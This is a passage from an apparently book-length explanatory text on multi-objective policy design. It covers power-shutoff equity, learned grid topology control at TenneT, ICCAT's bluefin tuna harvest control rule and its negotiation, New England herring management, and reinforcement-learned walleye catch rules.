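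To alternate shutoffs between areas, the policy's state must include past shutoffs as well as today's wind. The company also has to decide which measure of loss to equalize. If the town has ten times as many people as the other area, cutting the same amount of energy from both means a much smaller loss per person in the town. Equalizing hours without power could produce a different schedule.

Edison's comparison of a fire and a blackout ignores earlier shutoffs. It counts the tenth blackout of the year as the same $250 loss to a household as the first, although Edison says the value depends on how many interruptions a customer has already had. The commission has ordered the companies to study whether fire risks, and the spending to reduce them, affect disadvantaged communities differently. These studies accompany the spending plans, so they could influence who gets insulated wire, but they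 do not require the companies to rotate shutoffs among customers during a storm.

Better equipment can reduce the number of people who have to take turns losing power. In July 2026 Edison warned 5,631 customers of a possible shutoff. It moved about 1,390 customers to circuits outside the danger area and used higher wind thresholds where it had installed insulated wire. Many of the other circuits never met the conditions for a shutoff, and 65 customers lost power.

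## Overloaded power lines: learned policies for grid operators

A California power company prevents a fire by cutting off customers' power, but the operators of a high-voltage grid mostly open and close switches to keep everyone supplied. A line that carries too much current overheats and may disconnect. Its power then shifts to other lines and can overload them too, so a local fault can grow into a large blackout.

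Researchers have trained reinforcement learning (RL) policies to prevent line overloads, using small test grids and historical data from the Dutch grid. Operators have begun to try tools for this task, but those tools use other kinds of search instead of RL.

### Rerouting power through substations

Power divides among all the available paths according to their impedance (opposition to the current), so operators can't choose which line it takes, but they can change the paths. Inside a substation, lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins the bars. When the coupler is closed, all the lines meet at one electrical point. Opening it splits the substation in two, and power that arrives at one bar can leave only along the lines attached to that bar. Choosing between these layouts is called topology control.

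The usual alternative to switching is redispatch, in which the operator pays power plants to change their output. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) reports that this kind of congestion management cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024. Switching costs very little, but good layouts are hard to find because switches interact. On one grid studied in the paper, no single switching action helped, but some combinations removed seven-eighths of the overload.

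The grid should also survive the loss of any one component, a rule known as N-1. Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 100 megawatts (MW) and each carries 55. Neither is overloaded, but if one failed the other would have to carry 110, so the N-1 loading is 110 per cent. Koster's thesis *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (2025), based partly on observation in a control room of the Dutch grid operator TenneT, reports that operators sometimes let N-1 loading reach 100 to 120 per cent for a while, knowing that an overload could follow if the wrong component failed.

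### Three rewards on a five-bus grid

The first study to train a set of policies for this problem with multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL) came from Delft University of Technology and two grid operators. Lautenbacher, Rajaei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, used three rewards:

- Line loading squares each line's unused capacity and adds up the results. An overloaded line adds nothing.
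- Topological deviation counts the substations that differ from the normal layout, in which every coupler is closed. The policy earns a bonus for none, a small penalty for a few and a larger penalty for more.
- Switching frequency counts the switching actions within a period such as an hour or a day, and scores them in a similar way.

The normal layout leaves more paths open if something fails. Frequent switching wears out equipment and takes up the operators' attention.

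The published line-loading formula favours uneven loading. Two identical lines that are each half full score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while one full line and one empty line score 0 + 1 = 1. An operator would normally prefer the even split, so this may be an error in the paper. The formula also gives a line 1 per cent over its limit the same score as one 50 per cent over.

### How the program picks the next weights

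Each policy is trained on a weighted sum of the three rewards, and deep optimistic linear support (DOL) picks the weights. It starts by putting all the weight on one reward at a time. It then picks the weights for which a new policy could bring the largest improvement, as GPI-LS does on the Nile.

In an invented example, the two objectives are security and simplicity. Policy A, trained only for security, scores 10 on security and 0 on simplicity. Policy B, trained only for simplicity, scores 0 on security and 10 on simplicity. With equal weights of 0.5, each policy totals 5. Nothing found so far rules out a policy that scores 10 on both objectives, which would total 10. The possible gain is therefore 5, and DOL next trains a policy with equal weights.

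Suppose this produces policy C, which scores 8 on security and 7 on simplicity, for a weighted total of 7.5. C is the best of the three policies whenever the weight on security is between 0.27 and 0.78. The best policy changes at these two weights, which are called corners. DOL needs to consider only the corners, because the largest possible gain is always at one of them. If C is the best policy for equal weights, no policy's two scores can add up to more than 15. That limits the possible gain to 1.36 at the first corner and 1.11 at the second, so DOL next trains at the first corner, with a weight of 0.27 on security. It can save time by starting from the neural network it trained for the nearest earlier weights.

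The method is "optimistic" because it assumes that any gain not yet ruled out is achievable. It also assumes that each training run found the best policy for its weights, which RL can't guarantee, so one poor run can steer the search away from a useful compromise. Like any method based on weighted sums, DOL also misses policies on non-convex parts of the Pareto front.

### What the gains amount to

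Lautenbacher and colleagues compared DOL with weights drawn at random. DOL's average hypervolume was higher, at 44.6 against 37.4, but the standard deviations were 27 and 32, so this is weak evidence. The other measures favour DOL more clearly. Its policies were about twice as closely spaced, and their distance from the true front was 0.84, against 2.22 for random weights. The researchers had to estimate that front from the two methods' own results.

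They then compared the MORL policies with policies trained on line loading alone. The table shows how much of a simulated week passed, on average, before the grid failed.

| | Three objectives | Line loading only |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Three-quarters of the training | 90.4% | 85.0% |
| Half the training | 95.3% | 73.4% |
| Up to two random line failures a day | 97.7% | 58.6% |
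| Up to four random line failures a day | 90.3% | 66.5% |

With half the training steps, the MORL policies lasted about 37 hours longer in the week, a gain of 22 percentage points. The paper reports this as 22 per cent, but it is 30 per cent relative to the single-objective result.

This comparison is biased toward MORL. For each set of policies, the researchers reported the one that kept the grid running longest, and picking the best of several would raise the average even if the extra objectives did nothing. The "half the training" figure is also per policy, rather than for the whole set. The tests used only two weekly scenarios, and some results look like noise. For example, the MORL policies did better with half the training than with three-quarters, and the single-objective policies kept the grid running longer when lines failed more often.

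A later study, *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026), reached a contrasting result. It tested six rewards on a 14-bus grid, using a program that searches ahead and is modelled on the game-playing system AlphaZero. With a simple reward for survival, the program kept the grid running for 98.4 per cent of the available time, compared with 56 per cent for a composite reward that mixed several aims. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the extra aims drew the search away from moves that had short-term drawbacks but prevented a failure. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Lautenbacher's team tried many weightings and kept the best, while the composite reward had one fixed formula. But together they give little reason to believe that adding objectives reliably prevents blackouts.

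### A cheaper search on the Dutch grid

Training a new policy for every set of weights becomes very expensive on a real grid. El Manyari, Fuxjäger and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Multi-Objective Optimisation for Real-World Power Grid Topology Control*, a companion paper with two of the same authors, trained only one. They list five objectives that TenneT uses:

1. Keep line loading low in normal operation.
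2. Keep it low after the failure of any one component.
3. Change the layout at as few times of day as possible.
4. Open few couplers.
5. Make each change of layout small.

The paper optimises only the second and third. First, an RL program with fixed weights learns to propose a layout for each hour of the next day. A planner then combines these proposals. Among plans that change the layout once, it looks for the one with the lowest N-1 loading, then does the same for plans with two changes, and so on. One training run yields a set of compromises, but the planner can choose only from layouts the program proposed, so the fixed weights still affect what the operator sees.

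The researchers used historical TenneT data for a grid with 1,659 substations. Generating plans for a day took four to seven minutes. On each of the 31 test days from the same period as the training data, at least one plan removed every N-1 overload. The same was true on more than 75 per cent of 181 later days. On the rest, operators would have had to use redispatch or accept some risk.

### The tool in TenneT's control room

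The five objectives come from GridOptions, a decision tool that TenneT has tried in its control room. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version covering nine substations in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid with many requests to connect solar parks. The tool, which doesn't use RL, calculates the line loadings for every permitted layout and keeps the layouts that stay safe for many hours. It then draws many random sets of weights for the objectives and finds the best sequence of layouts for each set.

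This produces far more plans than anyone could read, so the tool groups similar ones and selects about 20 to 30. A table shows each plan hour by hour, with the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loadings above the warning levels. Operators can sort and filter the plans, and they make the final choice, sometimes using information the program did not have.

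Even 20 or 30 new plans a day were too many for operators, who must understand an unfamiliar layout thoroughly before they can use it. The first deployment therefore used a fixed shortlist, which TenneT expected to update about once a month after discussing it with the operators. Relatively simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. When Koster visited in 2025, the tool was still at an early stage, and operators compared its suggestions with their own judgement.

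### Larger grids in 2026

*Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents a new method that can find every possible compromise for a real day. The paper uses TenneT data for one very congested day, with about 20,000 to 39,000 layouts available each hour. The method treats consecutive hours with the same layout as a block. A day has only 300 possible blocks, so the program could work through the combinations in under three minutes once the line loadings were known.

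It found 83 trade-offs among four objectives: N-1 loading, open couplers, changes of layout and hours away from the normal layout. Every plan without an overload stayed away from the normal layout all day, and one of these plans used only a single change of layout. An evolutionary search with a 30-minute limit found no plan without an overload. This test is more revealing than those on the Nile, where nobody knows the true set of best trade-offs. An operator who saw only the evolutionary results might have paid for redispatch that wasn't needed.

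Planners at two European operators are evaluating a program by Westerbeck and colleagues that also uses evolutionary search. In under 15 minutes, it cut the N-1 overload from 1,269 to 160 MW on one grid and from 2,637 to 905 MW on the other. A simpler plan for the second grid cut the overload to 918 MW without splitting any substation, and the researchers expect operators to prefer it. Only 17 per cent of the plans from the fast, simplified calculation passed a full check.

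Researchers have also applied RL to larger grids, but mainly in simulation. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) includes a 118-bus test grid meant to resemble the French system around 2035. Britain's system operator, NESO, concluded in a review that tools for topology control are still used only in test environments or for limited control-room support.

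### Customers outside the reward

Engineers in one organisation chose TenneT's objectives, without rival interests like those around a lake or a river. The objectives still conflict, as the 83 compromises show, and each is a proxy for some harm to the public. High line loading can lead to a blackout or to expensive redispatch, which often relies on conventional power plants and so increases emissions. An unusual layout leaves fewer spare paths after a fault, and frequent switching can cause equipment failures and mistakes. None of the rewards measures the harm to customers who lose power when the grid fails.

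There is a good case for leaving customers out. A bakery and a steelworks both want the power line to stay in service, whereas lakeside owners and marsh birds need different water levels. Successful rerouting cuts nobody off, unlike a deliberate blackout. Most customers would have no useful opinion on how many couplers to open. There is also a practical reason, since Zetto and colleagues found that extra terms in a reward can make failure more likely.

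The first objection concerns the risk that remains when no plan removes every overload. The score used by Westerbeck and colleagues adds up the megawatts of overload across all lines, so 50 excess megawatts on a line whose loss would black out a town count the same as 50 on a line with several alternatives.

Koster watched an operator face such a choice when a line's loading rose to 110 and then 120 per cent of its limit. Two reroutings failed in simulation and redispatch was too slow, so the operator isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload but gave up N-1 security while two producers were asked to reduce their output. The people in that section presumably bore much of the extra risk, and none of TenneT's five objectives would have identified them.

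People waiting for a connection have a different complaint. Viebahn and colleagues report that congestion has led to refused connections in a growing number of Dutch regions, and hope that better switching will free some capacity. A manager at the regional network company Alliander told Enlit that 10,000 business customers were on its waiting list. The objectives count spare capacity only as safety, so a plan with a loading of 80 per cent scores better than one with 95 per cent, even if some of the difference could have supplied a new factory.

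An operator's decisions can also affect neighbouring countries. TenneT asked for an exemption from a European capacity rule because grid layouts abroad push power through Dutch lines in ways it cannot control. A reward that counts only an operator's own lines would leave out the power that its grid layout pushes through lines abroad.

Leaving customers out seems reasonable when an operator is choosing among plans that all remove the overload. When every plan leaves some risk, the operator should also see how much demand might go unmet, and where. Groeneveld and colleagues acknowledge that their objectives do not measure the risk of unmet demand. A single figure for the whole grid would help, but only separate figures for each area would show who is likely to lose power.

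## Atlantic bluefin tuna and herring: agreeing on the catch rule before the quota

TenneT's engineers could choose their own objectives, but a catch limit for Atlantic bluefin tuna needs the consent of more than 50 governments. They meet every year as the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), and until 2022 they bargained directly over the number of tonnes. In November 2022, having agreed on what a formula for calculating the limit should achieve, they adopted one. Scientists designed the formula by hand and tuned it in simulation, without reinforcement learning.

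Atlantic bluefin belong to two stocks. One spawns mainly in the Gulf of Mexico and the other in the Mediterranean, and they mix in the ocean between. ICCAT sets one catch limit for the western Atlantic and another for the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean, and divides each among its members.

Under the old system, plans for a catch limit could reverse within a year. In 2020, negotiators discussed cutting the western limit, according to Saving Seafood. In 2021, a new assessment estimated that the amount of fish had grown by 9 per cent in three years, and ICCAT raised the limit by 16 per cent. Conservation groups had complained about earlier decisions, and in *Backsliding by ICCAT Jeopardizes Future of Atlantic Fisheries* (2017), Pew Charitable Trusts accused the commission of ignoring what the tuna needed to recover. ICCAT (2022) admits in the document setting out the new formula that it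 "often had difficulties" in deciding the limits.

### Testing a catch rule in a simulated sea

A harvest control rule is a decision policy that sets the permitted catch from an estimate of the fish stock. In an invented example, boats may take 10 per cent of a stock of 100,000 tonnes or more. Below that size, the percentage shrinks in proportion to the stock. If the stock falls from 100,000 tonnes to 50,000, the percentage halves to 5 and the permitted catch falls from 10,000 tonnes to 2,500.

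However, nobody can count the fish, so the rule has to rely on an estimate. If the stock is really 50,000 tonnes but is estimated at 80,000, the same rule allows a catch of 8 per cent of 80,000, or 6,400 tonnes, which is more than two and a half times the intended catch. A rule that looks cautious may therefore be dangerous when the data are poor.

Management strategy evaluation (MSE) tests for this. For bluefin it worked as follows:

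1. Scientists built 48 operating models, which are simulated seas where the true number of fish is known. ICCAT's *BFT Management Strategy Evaluation (MSE)* (2022) describes two stocks moving among seven areas, with a history that starts in 1864. The 48 versions make different assumptions about the stocks, and in some of them a stock starts out badly depleted.
2. In each simulated year, the program generated the survey results and catch rates that scientists would have collected, including errors.
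3. The candidate rule calculated a quota from these imperfect data alone.
4. Simulated fleets took their catch, the remaining fish grew and bred, and the cycle continued for 30 years.
5. The program ran each model 48 times, which gives 2,304 runs for each rule, and scored the results.

The models also test how well a rule works when its assumptions about the fish are wrong. One candidate rule assumed that the two stocks always mix at the same rate, and it was tested in simulations where the rate varied.

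The evolutionary policy search for the Conowingo Dam also simulated each candidate through many futures and scored whole runs. A program generated the dam policies and returned a Pareto front, whereas several teams of scientists developed nine bluefin rules, of which four remained by October 2022. The bluefin rules faced a harder test because they had to work without the true stock size, while the dam policies could rely on the true lake level. But the search for a good bluefin rule was much narrower. Nine handmade rules cannot show the best possible compromise between catch and safety, so ICCAT could learn only how much catch it would have to give up for extra safety under the rules it had.

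### Four objectives with the numbers left blank

ICCAT (2018) agreed on four objectives but left the percentages blank. According to ICCAT, the headings came from earlier work on albacore, another tuna. Governments could accept all four objectives in this form because nobody yet knew what they would have to give up to meet them.

| Objective | Wording in 2018 | Adopted in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock status | More than a blank % chance of a healthy stock | At least 60%, measured in year 30 |
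| Safety | Less than a blank % chance of falling below a limit size | At most 15%, measured over years 11 to 30 |
| Yield | Highest overall catch | Highest overall catch in both areas |
| Stability | Quota changes of less than a blank % | At most 20% up or 35% down |

"Healthy" means that the spawning stock is at or above its target size and that boats are taking less than the corresponding share of it. The target is the size that would support the largest catch that can continue indefinitely.

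The target is "dynamic", meaning that it is a fixed fraction of the spawning stock that would exist if nobody had ever fished, given how many young fish actually survive. This baseline resembles the no-dam test on Lake Ontario. If warmer water killed half the young tuna every year, the target would eventually fall, and a much smaller stock could still count as healthy. That is a fair way to judge fishing, because fishing did not cause the loss, but it is less reassuring to anyone who cares how many tuna are in the sea.

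### How safety became 15 per cent

ICCAT's bluefin panel first chose probabilities for its goals in March 2019, setting a 60 per cent chance of a healthy stock and accepting a 15 per cent chance of falling below the limit (ICCAT's *Second Bluefin Tuna MSE Technical Meeting* (2019) repeats both figures). The governments did not define that limit until three years later.

In May 2022 the commission's scientists proposed a limit of 40 per cent of the target size, below which the stock would probably produce fewer young and support smaller catches. The panel accepted this limit but could not agree on the acceptable probability of the stock falling below it. According to ICCAT's *Report of the Second Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2 on Bluefin Tuna* (2022), a United States draft kept 15 per cent, while some unnamed members preferred 5 or 10. The panel used 15 for the time being so that the scientists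 could continue their tests.

The stricter options then disappeared one at a time. In July the panel dropped 5 per cent, when the scientists were worried about the number of combinations they had to test (ICCAT's *Third Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2 on Bluefin Tuna MSE* (2022)). In October it dropped 10 per cent, after the scientists said that this would require a significant cut in catches. They had tuned one candidate rule, though not the one ICCAT later adopted, to each level of risk:

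| Average yearly catch, in tonnes | 15% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|
| West, first 10 years | 2,630 | 1,240 |
| West, all 30 years | 2,360 | 710 |
| East, first 10 years | 41,780 | 38,480 |
| East, all 30 years | 36,790 | 34,300 |

The stricter allowance of 10 per cent would have reduced the eastern fleets' long-term catch by about 7 per cent and the western fleets' by 70 per cent. The western loss is so large because the western stock starts close to the limit in about a tenth of the operating models, which leaves almost no room within the allowance for anything else to go wrong. The size of the loss therefore depended heavily on which models the scientists had included, and a different set might have made it acceptable.

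The test ignores the first ten years because of the same depleted starting points. Some members objected in May that the draft's promise of safety "at any point" in the 30 years didn't match the scientists' plan to measure only years 11 to 30. The panel responded by adding the words "in principle". ICCAT openly states the shorter period in its final text, but a stock could still fall below the limit in 2027, recover by 2033 and count as safe. This is a sensible way to compare rules, because the stock's starting condition doesn't depend on which rule is chosen, but it offers little protection to a fishing community that could go bankrupt in 2028.

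The probability of crossing the limit also doesn't measure how far the stock falls below it. Under the rule that ICCAT adopted, the western stock fell to 19 per cent of its target size or lower in the worst 5 per cent of simulation runs, which is less than half the limit. Crossing the limit doesn't close the fishery either. ICCAT's *Report of the Fourth Intersessional Meeting of Panel 2 on Bluefin Tuna* (2022) explains that the limit exists only to evaluate rules in simulation, so it constrained the choice of rule but doesn't directly restrict fishing.

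ICCAT's *multiTT MSE* page now lists the same 15 per cent maximum for tropical tunas, though with only a 50 per cent chance of a healthy stock.

### What ICCAT gave up for a larger catch

The panel considered the choice between a 60 and a 70 per cent chance of a healthy stock its most important trade-off between catch and conservation, and had still not agreed on it in October. Supporters of 60 per cent argued that it was ICCAT's usual standard, and that it was already stricter here than in an ordinary assessment because the simulations included so many difficult futures. For the rule that ICCAT chose, with quotas set every three years, requiring 70 per cent would have reduced the average catch over 30 years by about a tenth, from 2,460 to 2,180 tonnes in the west and from 41,280 to 37,200 tonnes in the east. The commission chose 60 per cent in November.

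ICCAT also had to decide how often to recalculate the quotas. Several members wanted every two years, because a shorter cycle reacts faster when the stock declines. The European Union pressed for equal testing of a three-year cycle, which would mean less paperwork and steadier conditions for the industry. But with a three-year cycle and a 60 per cent target, no candidate rule met the safety condition if each cut was capped at 30 per cent. ICCAT chose the three-year cycle and raised the cap to 35 per cent, so fishing companies face less frequent quota changes, but the cuts can be larger.

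The scientists scaled each measure so that the best candidate scored 0 and the worst 1, then ranked the candidates by a weighted sum in which yield, stability and safety counted equally. As with California's wildfire scores, the result depends on the gap between the best and worst candidates on each measure as well as on the weights. The same rule came first at both 60 and 70 per cent, which is some reassurance, although its three-year version scored noticeably worse than its two-year version.

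### The bluefin formula

Doug Butterworth and Rebecca Rademeyer, of the University of Cape Town, designed the winning rule. It does not estimate the number of tuna. It starts with ten indices of abundance, five for each area, such as counts of larvae, aerial surveys and the catch rates of Japanese longline boats. The rule combines each area's five indices into a weighted average and then averages the latest three years available. The quota, before any limits, is

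catch in 2020 × multiplier × (recent index ÷ index in 2017)

The catch in 2020 was about 35,032 tonnes in the east and 2,269 in the west. If the multiplier is 1 and the index is at its 2017 level, the formula gives the 2020 catch. If the index falls below a threshold, the permitted share of the stock shrinks too, so when the index is half the threshold, the catch is a quarter of its level at the threshold.

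The next step reduces the size of each change by taking a square root. If the formula gives half the present quota, the new quota is 71 per cent of the present one, because the square root of 0.5 is about 0.71. Butterworth and Rademeyer (2022), in *BR CMP as at end August 2022*, report that this adjustment reduced the typical change in quota by about a quarter and barely worsened the other results. The caps of 20 per cent up and 35 per cent down apply after this step. The cap on cuts rarely matters, because a quota falls by 35 per cent only if the formula gives a cut of 58 per cent. Finally, ICCAT keeps the quota unchanged if the change would be less than 50 tonnes in the west or 1,000 in the east.

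The rule's designers adjusted its multipliers until 60 per cent of the runs ended with a healthy stock. The eastern multiplier rises from 1.235 in 2023 to 2.051 in 2027, while the western one falls from 0.81 to 0.586 by 2030. If the index stays the same, eastern boats are therefore allowed to catch more each year and western boats less.

One member had insisted that 60 per cent and 15 per cent were limits, not targets. But maximising catch within such limits usually means ending up at them. The adopted rule gives each stock almost exactly a 60 per cent chance of being healthy, and in the west it also reaches the 15 per cent safety limit.

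The designers also tripled the weights of three western indices to avoid a steep fall in quotas during the 2030s. This raised the three indices' share of the total weight from a little over half to more than three-quarters. All three are based on the catch rates of fishing boats and anglers in waters where the two stocks mix. The survey of larvae in the Gulf of Mexico, where western tuna spawn, has only 11 per cent of the weight. Many eastern fish swim in western waters, so they could raise the western quota even if the Gulf's spawners did badly. The rule passed simulations that included mixing, but its safety in the west depends on those simulations having represented the mixing reasonably well.

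### The first two rounds of quotas

The first quotas under the rule applied from 2023 to 2025. The eastern limit rose to 40,570 tonnes, and the western limit stayed at 2,726 tonnes (NOAA Fisheries, *NOAA HMS AP ICCAT Update 2023*, 2023). The western formula gave about 2,690 tonnes in the simulations, so the western limit probably stayed the same because the difference was below the 50-tonne minimum for a change.

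In November 2025 the commission applied the rule again to set catch limits for 2026 to 2028. The limits rose by 13 per cent to 3,081.6 tonnes in the west and by 19.3 per cent to 48,403 tonnes in the east (ICCAT, 2025).

The eastern quota rose even though the eastern survey index appears to have fallen. The eastern multiplier was due to rise by half between 2023 and 2026, so an unchanged index would have raised the quota by the full 20 per cent. The actual increase was slightly smaller, which implies that the index had fallen, assuming that the scientists used the published constants and did not revise the earlier data. On the same assumptions, the western index must have risen by 40 to 50 per cent, because the multiplier there was falling.

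Two rounds are too few to judge a rule designed for 30 years, and neither tested it on a serious cut. The simulations suggest that one will come, since the average catch in the east is about 48,400 tonnes over the first ten years but 41,300 over all 30. The scientists will next run the rule in 2028, when ICCAT must also complete its first review.

### From the total to the shares

During the talks in July 2022, one member argued that the new rule would make decisions about the total catch much easier. So far that seems right. ICCAT adopted the calculated totals both times, and in November 2026 bluefin quotas were not up for change, according to Ruta Pesquera's *Unos 60 países negociarán en Portugal las cuotas de atunes* (2026). But a formula is easy to follow while it produces larger quotas. Members could still refuse to follow it when it requires a cut, although they would be breaking an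 explicit commitment.

None of the four objectives covers who gets the fish, and members continued to dispute that. ICCAT describes the 2025 talks as "long and intense", and The Fisherman's *U.S. Gets Small Bluefin Increase For ’26 While Europe Goes All In* quotes an industry observer who called them contentious. The members admitted Mauritania, Namibia, Panama and Senegal to the fishery, according to Europêche, the European fishing industry's association. The European Union's quota rose from 21,503 to 25,164 tonnes (Agence Europe's *ICCAT increases bluefin tuna catch quotas for EU fleet by 16%* (2025)), but its share of the eastern total fell from 53 to 52 per cent. At its old share it would have received about 490 tonnes more. Europêche's president complained of a "worrying precedent". The deal was easier to reach because the total rose, so the newcomers could get fish without any cut to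 Europe's tonnage.

Governments also disagree about what counts towards a quota. The United States planned to count only commercial catches against its western quota and to report recreational catches separately. The European Union objected that the limit calculated under the rule covered all fishing. The objection is strong because if anglers' catches are not counted, the total catch can be higher than in the simulations, and the 15 per cent figure no longer applies to the real fishery.

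Governments can also dispute the model. The United States obtained a promise of further talks on how the two stocks mix, which could eventually change the balance between eastern and western catches, according to The Log. New evidence about mixing should affect the rule, but a government that wants a larger quota now has a reason to argue about genetics and tagging data rather than about tonnes, as it did before.

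In other tuna fisheries too, a limit on the total catch protects few fish if nobody accepts a share of it. In November 2026 ICCAT's members again failed to divide the catch of yellowfin tuna, although boats had exceeded the total limit for 12 years (Bylett (2026), *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*). In September 2026 governments agreed on a long-term catch rule for Pacific bluefin, which had once fallen to 2.6 per cent of its historic population (De Augustinis (2026), *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help*). The draft already included a temporary exception, for 2027 and 2028, to its cap on quota changes. Pew urged members not to allow more exceptions, according to a meeting record from WCPFC, the fisheries commission for the western and central Pacific.

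### Herring as catch and as food

Fishing companies and conservation groups could influence the bluefin objectives mainly through their governments. In New England, the people affected by the herring fishery helped write its objectives directly. Herring fishermen, who sell much of their catch to lobster fishermen as bait, see harm as lost catch, while tuna fishermen, whale-watching companies and bird conservationists see it as lost food for tuna, whales and seabirds.

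The New England Fishery Management Council, which drafts the fishing rules for federal waters, held two public workshops in 2016 where participants proposed objectives, performance measures and types of catch rule for a management strategy evaluation. The measures covered the catch's size, value and year-to-year variation, the risk of depleting the stock, and the condition of predators. Scientists then tested the rules in eight simulations, which differed in how productive the herring were, how well they grew and whether the stock assessments were biased.

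For the predators, the scientists used the weight of bluefin tuna, the breeding success of common terns and the abundance of spiny dogfish, a small shark. They did not have enough data to model whales in the same way. The predator results differed little between catch rules. Tuna weight, for example, depended more on how heavy each herring was than on how many herring there were.

A herring company could reasonably conclude that a stricter rule would do little for tuna, but the simulations did not track where boats fished. Terns feed close to their colonies, so they could go hungry after trawlers cleared the nearby water of herring, even if there were plenty elsewhere. Many of the complaints in New England were about this kind of local shortage.

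The council chose its rule in 2018 as part of Amendment 8, which took effect in 2021. While the spawning stock is at least half its target size, boats may fish at up to 80 per cent of the rate that would give the largest sustainable catch. Below half, that percentage falls in a straight line and reaches zero when the stock is at 10 per cent of its target. At a quarter of the target, for instance, it is 30 per cent. The 80 per cent cap leaves some herring for predators, but the rule has no term for tuna, terns or whales.

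Amendment 8 dealt with local shortages separately, by banning midwater trawlers from a strip of coastal water at least 12 nautical miles wide. Herring companies sued, and in March 2022 a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the ban. The court found that the government had not shown that the ban promoted conservation, which the law requires of measures that allocate fishing rights. The people worried about local food for predators lost the measure aimed most directly at their complaint. The catch rule survived, but it is based on the total stock.

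By then the herring stock had shrunk. Few young fish had survived in most years since about 2013, and in 2020 scientists classed the stock as overfished. The yearly catch limit fell from about 105,000 tonnes in 2016 to less than 3,000 in 2025. The rule did not cause the decline, which began before it took effect, and the low limits are roughly what the rule was meant to produce when herring are scarce. But the workshops took place when assessments still showed a healthy stock, and the participants mostly discussed how to share its benefits. With so few herring left, a catch limit low enough to ruin a bait supplier can still leave the terns short of food.

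## Catch rules learned by reinforcement learning

The tuna commission could choose only among the nine bluefin rules that scientists had written by hand. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design in complex fishery settings*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning (RL) to look for better rules that nobody had thought of. They studied walleye, a freshwater fish popular with anglers, in the lakes of Alberta, Canada. Their program learned from individual yearly decisions, so this is RL in the narrow sense, but it learned only in simulation. They repeated the search for three definitions of a good fishery, which shows how the best rule changes with the definition.

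### A lake that depends on rare good years

Alberta allots special licences by lottery for 15 to 30 walleye lakes and limits each lake's catch. The simulator tracks the fish of one lake in 20 age classes. In most years, the number of young fish varies moderately around what the spawning stock would normally produce, but each year has a 2.5 per cent chance of a boom, in which 10 to 30 times the normal number survive. Each run lasts 1,000 years so that it includes about 25 booms.

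A thousand years gives a reliable average, but a person might fish for only 40. The chance of 40 years without a boom is 0.975 to the 40th power, or about 36 per cent. A rule could therefore have an excellent average even if many people fish all their lives without any of the booms that raise it.

Each year, a policy receives only the total weight of the fish that the nets in a simulated survey can catch (the biomass) and, in some versions, their mean weight. Mean weight can matter because 100 fish of half a kilogram and 25 fish of two kilograms have the same biomass but will develop very differently. The published formulas add no random error to either measurement, so this test is easier than the one for bluefin tuna, where the rules had to work with misleading data.

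### Three kinds of rule

The simplest rule takes the same share of the catchable fish every year.

A precautionary rule takes nothing when the stock is small and then raises the share in a straight line, like a ramp, until it reaches a maximum. If B is the biomass, the share is

- 0 when B is below x₁
- y × (B − x₁) ÷ (x₂ − x₁) when B is between x₁ and x₂
- y when B is above x₂

Canada's recommended default sets x₁ and x₂ to 40 and 80 per cent of the stock size that gives the largest sustainable catch, and y to the best constant share. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues tested this default and also searched for better values for all three. Their search program tried 70 settings, averaged 200 simulated runs for each, and used the earlier results to choose the next setting, much like the SMAC search for fire policies in Oregon.

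The third kind of rule is a neural network that turns the survey numbers into a harvest rate. Its three layers have 64, 32 and 16 units, which gives it about 2,800 adjustable numbers when it receives both biomass and mean weight. The network can closely imitate a ramp if a ramp is best, but can also take many other shapes.

The researchers trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL method. The program fishes the simulated lake and compares each decision's reward with the reward it predicted. It then adjusts the network to favour decisions that earned more than predicted, but limits each adjustment so that a few lucky years cannot change the rule drastically. Training took 6 million simulated years and just under two hours on one graphics processor.

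Ramps and constant rates come from older work that solved much simpler fish models exactly. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, examines when an exact solution to a simplified model is better than an approximate solution to a more accurate one. The walleye study is a useful test case because real walleye stocks violate the simple models' assumptions.

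### Three definitions of a good fishery

The study calls its reward a utility function. The total-harvest utility is the weight of fish caught each year. It could represent the goal of a company that sells fish by the tonne, or of an agency with a legal duty to maximise the sustainable catch.

The steady-catch utility raises each year's catch to the power 0.6, so each extra tonne in a year adds less than the one before. The first tonne adds 1 point and the eleventh adds 0.23. Two years of 10 tonnes score 7.96 together, while 20 tonnes followed by nothing scores 6.03. The good year would have to bring in about 32 tonnes to make up for the empty one. This could suit a fishing guide or a processing plant with wages to pay every year. However, the order of the years does not affect the score. Catches of 5, 15, 5 and 15 tonnes score the same as 5, 5, 15 and 15, although a plant that has to hire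 and dismiss workers might much prefer the second sequence.

The trophy utility counts only fish above the tenth age class. It could represent anglers who want a large fish, and the researchers add that some processing machines handle only certain sizes. In the simulator, fish become easy to catch at about age five, so fishing also kills many younger fish that would have counted later.

### How the ramp changes

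For total harvest, the best ramp had x₁ = 0.48 and x₂ = 2.09, in the model's units of biomass, and y = 0.80. At a stock size of 1.0, the harvest rate is 0.80 × (1.0 − 0.48) ÷ (2.09 − 0.48), or about 26 per cent. The table gives the same calculation at three stock sizes for the best ramp for each utility, with the default ramp for total harvest as a comparison.

| Stock size | Total harvest | Steady catch | Trophy fish | Default ramp |
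|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 26% | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| 2.5 | 80% | 25% | 8% | 7% |

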